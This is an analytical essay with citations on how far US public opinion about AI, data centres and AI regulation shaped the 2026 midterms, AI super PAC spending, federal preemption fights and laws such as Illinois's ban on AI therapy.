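| Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote | Data-centre construction, 30% | The situation in Iran, 47% |

People could give several answers in all of these polls. In AP-NORC's, the shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so respondents chose more than three of those five on average. Most of the 35% who chose AI also chose other issues, which they probably considered more important. In Navigator's poll, 16% named AI, so at most 16% put it first, and the true share is likely below 10%.

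The other surveys rank the issues in much the same order. In Gallup's polling, the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In a Pew poll, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Economic issues also ranked highest in NBC's exit polls, where voters preferred the Democrats on almost every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

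Some of the worry about the economy may be worry about AI. A voter who fears losing his job to AI can answer "jobs and the economy" without mentioning AI. Rankings of issues therefore understate how much AI matters to voters, though these figures don't show by how much. The robot studies suggest that a politician who interprets such an answer as a complaint about trade or prices may win his vote without offering anything on automation.

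The other two conditions are also only weakly met. In Navigator's poll, 19% of respondents said Trump and the Republicans in Congress were focused on AI, and 13% said the Democrats were. Voters in a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy research organisation, trusted the two parties almost equally on AI (38% for the Democrats and 37% for the Republicans), and AP-NORC found that the largest group of respondents trusted neither. If voters see no difference between the parties on AI, even strong feelings about it won't help them choose.

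People who vote could also differ from the rest of the public in how much regulation they want. Pew's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that Democratic supporters were 17 points more likely than Republican supporters to call themselves extremely motivated to vote in 2026. Democrats also want more regulation than Republicans do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. If the electorate were split evenly between the parties, 69% of voters would hold that view, rising to 70% with a 54 to 46 split in the Democrats' favor. Higher Democratic turnout therefore hardly changes how much regulation voters want, and matters more for which party's lawmakers write the rules.

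### What the AI super PACs paid for

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In 2026, two networks of super PACs spent money on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

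Headlines after the election gave a much larger sum. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency money together. In the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning, the side those industries supported lost nine. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on the races they won. But about $170 million of the total came from cryptocurrency companies that wanted friendly rules for their own business, so most of the money had nothing to do with AI. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, spent $58.6 million on three competitive general-election races that it lost, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

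The AI industry's political money went largely to primaries, in which each party's voters choose their candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), written for The Intercept, tracks the spending, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million concerned a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a law regulating AI companies. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

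Bores lost his primary in June, but the industry's money can't easily explain his defeat, because Leading the Future spent a little over $8.1 million against him while Public First spent about $15 million for him. (These later figures from Stan add up to slightly more than The Intercept's.) Voters didn't reject regulation either, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Even a voter who cared only about that issue had little reason to prefer one candidate over the other. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

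Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Backing candidates who are sure to win improves a network's record without changing any result. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 out of 92 (91%). A lawmaker who hears only the 91% may believe that the network can decide her race.

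Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. That was nearly half of its general-election spending, and Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. In the closest races Fortune examined, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

Voters may not have known that the industry paid for advertisements they saw, in which case they could hardly punish it for them. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

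### A backlash against AI or a Democratic wave

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and many observers attributed this partly to the issue of AI. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, helped shape key races. According to Stan, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

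Republicans backed by AI money may instead have lost, like other Republicans, because voters were angry with the president and his party. A month before the election, 30% of Americans approved of Trump's performance, and Democratic candidates for the House led by 8 points among registered voters (Kiley and colleagues). About 44% of voters described their vote as one against Trump, a larger share than counted AI among their most important issues in AP-NORC's poll.

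Most Republicans backed by Public First, the pro-regulation network, in close races lost, as did other Republicans. This is the best evidence of a general swing against the party. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than the others. The evidence is limited because there were few such races and few voters can have known which network backed whom, but it fits a general swing better than a judgement on AI policy.

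Past results allow a rough check on individual races. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points in 2024, so an 8-point Democratic lead means a swing of about 9.5 points. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his Senate seat in Ohio by under 4 points in 2024 and won the state's other seat in 2026. A 9.5-point swing would have given him a comfortable win even if data centres had not been an issue in the campaign. Graham's loss in South Carolina is harder to explain, because Trump won the state by about 18 points in 2024 and the same swing would have left a Republican about 8 points ahead.

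Something besides the national mood must have helped Andrews, and data centres are a plausible explanation. By calling her opponent "Data Center Darline," she showed voters how the two differed on the issue. But a weak opponent or another local issue could have helped her as much, and a Senate race doesn't always follow the presidential vote, so one surprising result isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

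#### What the exit polls can show

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS News concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. In the Ohio exit poll, Brown, the Democrat, also won among voters who opposed local data centres (CBS News, 2026).

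Most opponents of data centres could vote Democratic even if the issue changed no one's vote. In Navigator's September survey, 63% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If the two parties had equal numbers of voters and everyone voted for their own party, 54% of opponents would vote Democratic (63 ÷ 116). The share would be higher in a year when Democrats won.

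A better test is whether Republicans who opposed data centres were more likely to vote against their party than other Republicans. CBS News reports only that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area and that they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. The issue may have changed a few of their votes, enough to matter in a close race, but it clearly didn't change most of them.

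#### When the question is on the ballot

Voters behaved very differently when they could vote on data centres directly. On the day they elected the new Congress, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a permanent ban, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as the first in the nation.

A ballot measure satisfies all three conditions. Voters don't have to weigh data centres against the cost of living, because the measure is only about data centres. The two choices differ by design, and voters can read the difference on the ballot. A Republican can reject the data centre and vote for a Republican senator on the same day, as many evidently did. Towns where people are already angry are more likely to hold such votes, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. It still shows that a lack of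 feeling doesn't explain the weak link between opinion on data centres and votes for candidates.

Candidates may also have weakened that link by agreeing with voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was chief among the elected leaders who changed course on data centres in 2026, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026). By June, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, hadn't joined Senator Sanders's call for a halt to construction. In August he said there should be no more approvals until the federal government had set guardrails, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). When candidates on both sides move towards the public, an issue can change policy without changing anyone's vote, and it would then appear to have hardly mattered in an exit poll.

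### What anger over data centres has to do with human work

Support for data centers fell sharply within about a year. In March 2025, 65% of voters favored building them across the United States and 14% were opposed. By April 2026, about 36% were in favor and about 53% opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. Opposition to having one nearby also grew, from 49% in Annenberg's poll early in 2026 to 61% that summer, as PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports.

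Some journalists treat this as part of a larger conflict over AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) calls the buildings "unlikely fault lines" in a fight over a technology that could disrupt the job market. People who fear for their jobs may go to meetings about a data centre because they can stop a building in their own town, and they have no similar way to vote against a language model or raise their fears about work.

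People's stated concerns about data centres are mostly about resources rather than AI. When Navigator asked about these concerns, 44% mentioned energy use and higher utility bills, 38% scarce water, 29% a less reliable power supply, and 24% secrecy or too little say for local residents. In a Gallup poll of people concerned about construction in their area, half cited the drain on resources as their top worry and only 14% cited negative views of AI itself (RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*). So even if every adult were concerned, no more than about one in seven would be objecting chiefly to AI. Some of those objections may be about privacy or safety rather than work.

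Stated reasons can mislead, as the research on people who moralise AI showed. Someone who dislikes AI might mention water because it sounds more respectable. But experiments on data centres are consistent with the stated reasons. In April 2026, Change Research asked voters about data centres in two ways. Some read a version that mentioned AI as a use, and others read one that described data centres only as places to store and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it did not. Many people who read the second version must have thought of AI anyway, so its true influence could be larger than 4 points.

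Questions about costs and water produce much larger changes. Support for a local data centre fell by half if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. When the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centres recycle their water and reuse it for up to a decade, net support rose by 31 points, equivalent to about one voter in six switching from opposition to support. The voters heard no opposing case, so the effect in a real campaign would be smaller. Still, people who opposed data centres because they wanted to keep human work for humans would have no reason to change their minds over recycled water.

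Most of this opposition therefore resembles the performance-based kind. It concerns problems that companies can reduce or pay for, and it could fade if they do. The share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly because concern grew among Democrats (Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Someone with this concern could consistently welcome an AI doctor that ran on clean power.

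Distrust of large companies may connect the two issues better than feelings about AI do. OPB notes that data centres suited the main themes of El-Sayed's campaign, populist economics and getting money out of politics, though they weren't its centrepiece. A voter who thinks technology companies pass their electricity costs on to residents may also think they will keep the savings when AI replaces staff. That voter could support rules about AI at work if a candidate made the connection. But stopping a data centre doesn't protect jobs from AI, because the company can build in another county and local employers can still use the same software over the internet.

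## How far lawmakers follow public opinion on AI

Lawmakers can act on public opinion before an election, and they have had several chances to do so on AI. Since 2025, Republican leaders and the White House have repeatedly pursued preemption, a federal law or order that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. More Americans oppose preemption than support it, and Congress hasn't passed it. But Congress also hasn't passed the federal safety rules that most Americans want, so public opinion may have done less to stop preemption in Congress than it seems.

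### How opinion reaches a legislator

The most familiar way public opinion influences lawmakers is through their fear of losing office. A senator who expects an attack advertisement about chatbots and children can avoid it by changing her vote. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist Douglas Arnold argued that legislators worry even about voters who aren't paying attention, because an opponent might later tell them about an unpopular vote. An issue that is a low priority for voters can therefore influence a lawmaker if someone is ready to publicise it.

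Voters can also replace a lawmaker who won't change position. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, compared US House districts that a party had narrowly won with districts it had narrowly lost. Winning a seat, even by a few votes, makes a party much stronger there at the next election. If fear of losing shaped policy, candidates of both parties should then move towards the stronger party's position. Lee and colleagues found no such shift in how the winners voted in Congress, so elections seemed to change policy mainly by changing who held the seat. They studied whole voting records, though, so a member with fixed views on issues such as tax may still respond to voters on a single AI amendment.

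Some lawmakers might follow public opinion if they knew what it was. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature. They sent half the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because the selection was random, party loyalty and donations can't explain the difference. But New Mexico's legislators are unpaid and have few staff, so they probably had more to learn from a poll than a US senator would.

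Lawmakers often misjudge public opinion without such help. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 state-level politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians of both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were. One likely reason is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often. The surveys date from 2012 and 2014 and didn't cover AI, but a similar bias would make Republican lawmakers underestimate how many of their voters want AI regulated.

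Publishing more polls may not help lawmakers judge public opinion more accurately. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 state legislators a website showing their constituents' opinions, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

### Whose opinion gets through

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared poll answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes, from 1981 to 2002, with what the federal government did within four years. The views of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted the outcome fairly well. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, middle-income opinion predicted almost nothing.

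Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Using Gilens and Page's data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That is much closer to equality than Gilens and Page's main result, though the middle class has little power of its own if it gets what it wants only because the rich want it too.

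Gilens and Page also found, more importantly for AI, that even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Large majorities therefore often fail to get the changes they want, even without any special influence from the AI industry. Many of the polls showing majorities for AI rules date from 2023 or later, so the four years that Gilens and Page allowed for a change to happen have not yet passed.

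Companies have another advantage when few people follow an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, because voters ignored the subject and politicians relied on business for expertise. Culpepper argued that this advantage shrinks once an issue becomes prominent.

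The fight over preemption began much as he describes. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a huge budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. According to News From The States (2025), the provision then grew less popular with lawmakers, state officials and advocacy groups.

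### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The Senate's milder version would only have barred states that regulated AI from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed it. Supporters said conflicting state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

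Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the AI moratorium from the budget reconciliation bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), which reproduces the official legislative history, lists the vote as Record Vote 363, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* gives the same count.

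The 99–1 vote exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat wanted to remove it, only four Republicans had to join them. Once four had, the others gained nothing by voting for an unpopular provision that was certain to lose. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that Cruz himself voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). He had an interest in saying so, but the vote could still have followed a close fight the night before.

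### What the Institute for Family Studies asked

Much of the polling on preemption comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group that has publicly opposed it. The group polled 1,000 voters in June 2025, 2,000 in September and 1,000 in November. In June and November, opponents of preemption outnumbered supporters about three to one. In September, voters preferred by nine to one that Congress put children's safety ahead of laws to advance the AI industry, such as preemption. Because that question had voters choose between children and an industry, the result is weak evidence of what they would think of a national standard that also protected children.

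*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a larger survey for the institute, covering almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Nationally, 62% supported letting states set their own rules for AI in homes and companies, and 76% wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The researchers say they tried to word every question neutrally. They cite respondents' complaints that the survey favored the AI industry as evidence, but complaints from people angry enough to leave a comment are weak evidence of neutral wording.

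In an experiment within the same survey, respondents imagined that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, "limiting state AI regulation", or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. They said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican candidates who supported limiting state regulation lost support among voters of both parties. In Democratic states, Republican voters favored such candidates.

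This result could explain why some Republican senators feared the issue, but it is based on small groups of respondents. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state make 36 groups of about 170 respondents each. If 60% of a group said the position would change their support in either direction, the margin of error on the net effect would be about 12 percentage points. None of the six states with extra respondents is Democratic, so the result for Democratic states is the least certain.

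Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". The question mentions only one position, while a real voter also has views on prices, immigration and the candidates. The wording fits the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return, better than later bills that combine limits on the states with federal requirements.

### Voters, governors or parents?

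Cruz lost the vote because his compromise with Blackburn collapsed overnight, too quickly for public opinion to have changed much. Blackburn said that the text didn't satisfy "those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cruz said that Trump had called the deal terrific and that "outside interests" had opposed it. Both accounts suggest the influence of organised groups, which read draft amendments that few voters see.

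A majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, and more than 260 state lawmakers signed another letter. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to senators. Members of the Consumer Federation of America telephoned their senators, according to its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), though a campaign group has reason to exaggerate its own role. Some Republicans also objected because the provision put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025).

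The Republican governors probably had the most influence on Republican lawmakers, because they know the voters and can support a challenger in a primary. They were also defending their own powers, so they would have objected whatever the polls showed. Child-safety groups seem to have mattered most to Blackburn, judging by her own explanation.

Public opinion may still have made the pressure effective. In Arnold's account, a threat to publicise a vote frightens lawmakers only if the public would dislike that vote. If voters had liked the moratorium, senators could have ignored the parents and the governors more safely. But public opinion was against the moratorium, as were the governors, attorneys general and parents, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. The roll call doesn't help either, because almost everyone voted the same way. A better test would use the dates on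 which Republican senators came out against the moratorium to check whether the earliest opponents came from states where voters opposed it, states whose governors had signed the letter, or states with AI laws to protect.

### Preemption since the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to a legal foundation's blog (WLF, 2026). State politicians of both parties objected. *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025) quotes a Democratic state senator from Connecticut calling preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". Congress left preemption out of the bill, and Trump turned to an executive order.

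| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ban them for ten years (House); withhold AI infrastructure money (Senate) | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Defence bill | Block state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court; withhold some broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
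| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Override laws on AI development for three years | A narrower bill followed in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat conflicting laws as already preempted | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new duties on AI developers in three areas | No vote in the full House |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can attach conditions to some federal money and direct federal lawyers to sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to override state AI laws. No court had settled the question by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

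Lawsuits may push a state to weaken an AI law before any court rules. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notifying people. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 after businesses complained, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already under way. Most Americans wanted stronger AI rules at the time.

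Each proposal in Congress to limit state AI laws has been narrower than the last. The House's ten-year ban covered nearly all state AI regulation. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI, including employers. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws stricter than the federal one even in those three areas.

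The exceptions match the demands of organised opponents, above all child-safety groups and the states, more closely than they match any poll finding. They also reflect the Senate's voting rules. The Center for American Progress explains that the 2025 moratorium was in a budget bill, which needs a simple majority, but an ordinary preemption bill would probably need 60 votes and therefore support from both parties. Obernolte would have had to offer Democrats something even if the public had been indifferent.

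### The president's words and the polls

Trump's tone on AI softened in the autumn of 2026, when he was polling badly on his handling of it. On September 14, after leaders of AI companies warned about the technology and asked for regulation, he called the warnings a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Around the start of October, he said that several large developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that the agreements set no penalty for breaking them.

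In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Five polls measured Trump's standing on AI between July and November. They include Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters called *Trump and AI* (2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some polls let people answer "unsure", so the last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

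| Poll | Time | Approve | Disapprove | Approve, among those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | July | 30% | 47% | 39% |
| UMass Poll | Published September 14 | 23% | 57% | 29% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | 19% | 52% | 27% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | September 24–28 | 31% | 67% | 32% |
| EconoTimes | November | 26% | 56% | 32% |

Trump's ratings seem to have fallen before the "hoax" posts and then stayed about the same while his tone changed. Comparisons between pollsters are rough, but the University of Massachusetts's own surveys also show a decline, with the share who said he had handled AI poorly rising seven points between March and September. His ratings were therefore bad both when he dismissed the risks and when he acknowledged them. If polls caused the change in tone, we would still need to explain why his tone didn't change earlier.

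Other polls gave him little reason to change his position. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favorable views of AI itself rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%.

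Zapler (2026) argues in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* that Trump follows his instincts instead of polls, citing his support for AI, tariffs and the war in Iran. A White House spokesperson replied that those instincts put American workers first. But Trump does sometimes give way on an unpopular position. Zapler also describes how he resisted releasing the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and then reversed himself.

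Timing alone can't show influence, because other things happening in those weeks could have changed what Trump said even if he never saw a poll. Company leaders were asking for rules, the midterms were approaching, and Republican candidates had to answer questions about AI. Stronger evidence would be an internal memo that cited poll results, or a pattern over many issues in which his statements moved after opinion did and moved back when the pressure eased. A randomised test like Butler and Nickerson's would be stronger still, but it needs many politicians, so it can't be run on a single president.

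Public opinion may also have had little influence on Trump. His words changed more than his policy, which still relied on voluntary agreements. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that politicians often use polls to find appealing language for a policy they have already chosen. Talking about guardrails while opposing robust regulation would fit that description. Signing a bill with binding audits would be much better evidence that public opinion had moved him than his change in language.

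### Majorities for regulation, but no federal law

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter government regulation of AI. 商傳媒 reports that 57% thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, including a third of Republicans, and 54% said the same of Congress. Yet Congress had passed no law regulating AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

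Low salience explains part of this. Gold reports that AI came last among 13 issues in a poll for Alex Bores's organisation, which would have liked a higher ranking. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) and 商傳媒. But few people vote on the issue, so lawmakers who do nothing about it face fairly little political risk.

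A lawmaker can satisfy some voters without passing anything. The political scientist David Mayhew pointed out in 1974 that members of Congress get credit for taking a position, whatever happens to the bill. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills. In September, some House Democrats called for delaying the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The Republicans who controlled the calendar were unlikely to agree.

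In late September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election concerned AI's effect on electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) calls it relatively toothless. Voters have been angriest about data centres and power bills, which supports the salience explanation that lawmakers act when voters care strongly about an issue. However, the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, when AI was probably even less salient. Senators only had to remove a provision, while a new regulatory law has to get through both chambers and past the president.

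That difference also limits how much industry money can explain. Opponents of a bill need to stop it at only one stage, so money is more effective at blocking regulation than at passing preemption, which the industry's supporters have failed to do. Super PACs may have made some lawmakers cautious, but rival networks paid for campaigns on both sides, and leaders of AI companies were asking for regulation in September. Money may therefore affect what a bill contains, for example by making preemption a condition of federal rules, more than it affects whether anyone wants a bill.

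Republican leaders find the argument about China persuasive, though few voters rank competition with China above human control of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that under a moratorium on AI development the country would lose "our edge to China" and that companies could regulate themselves. The argument about China is much weaker against audits and incident reports than against a moratorium, because they would let development continue. Rivalry with China therefore can't fully explain why Congress hasn't required those either.

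Disagreement over what to pass is the strongest immediate explanation. Roll Call describes at least four bipartisan efforts. Besides Obernolte and Trahan's bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a mandatory "kill switch", and Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still drafting theirs. Preemption makes the disagreement harder to settle. Some Democrats and safety groups reject Obernolte and Trahan's bill because it would override state laws, while industry and many Republicans want a federal law largely because it could create a single national rulebook. Polls on whether people want "more regulation" do not help lawmakers choose between these bills.

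Leaders never put any of the bills to a vote, and disagreement doesn't explain why. Johnson decides what reaches the House floor, and he and the president opposed new restrictions. The president can also veto a bill, which then needs two-thirds of both chambers to pass. They risk little by resisting, because AI is a low priority for voters and few will punish them for a vote that never takes place.

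The new Congress will help separate these explanations. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so Johnson will no longer set the agenda. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expects the best opportunity for AI legislation to come soon after the midterms, before the next primaries. If Republican control of the calendar was the main obstacle, the House is likely to vote on a safety bill early in the year. Trahan's plan to let stricter state laws stand should win over some Democrats, but industry would lose much of what it wanted from the bargain. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the same president could veto any that pass.

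## Laws and contracts that reserve work for humans

While Congress has argued over AI, states, foreign parliaments, courts and unions have made rules that keep people in particular jobs or decisions. Some bar AI from a job entirely. Others require a person to make or check a decision, limit when an employer may dismiss workers because of AI, or make companies disclose that they use it. The table lists the main examples and who pressed for them.

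| Rule | What it does | Who pressed for it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law, 2025 | Bans AI from conducting therapy | Social workers' association and state regulator, amid reports of harmful chatbots | In force |
| Italy's Law 132, 2025 | Limits AI to a supporting role in the professions | National government | In force |
| Hollywood writers' contract, 2023 | Stops studios from treating AI as a writer | Union, through a strike | Ran until May 2026 |
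| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems | EU legislators | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California's Senate Bill 7, 2025 | Would have required human review of AI-based dismissals | Unions | Vetoed |
| Beijing dismissal case, 2025 | Treats replacement by AI as insufficient grounds for dismissal | One worker, under general labour law | Published as guidance |
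| New York layoff form, 2025 | Asks employers whether AI contributed to layoffs | Governor | In use |

### Keeping AI out of a job

Illinois has the clearest ban. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan AI writes. They can still use AI to book appointments, process bills and keep notes, but they need the client's written consent if a session is recorded or transcribed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

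The ban doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Someone can probably still talk to a general chatbot about their divorce, as long as the company doesn't offer it as therapy. The Act's definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, so its limits on professionals' use of AI don't apply to psychiatrists.

The bill passed both chambers unanimously and became law on August 1, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the announcement by the state's licensing regulator (IDFPR), credits IDFPR, lawmakers and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. It cites a news report that a therapy chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. It also lists protecting the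 jobs of the state's thousands of mental health workers among the law's benefits, though the Act's statement of purpose mentions only people who seek therapy.

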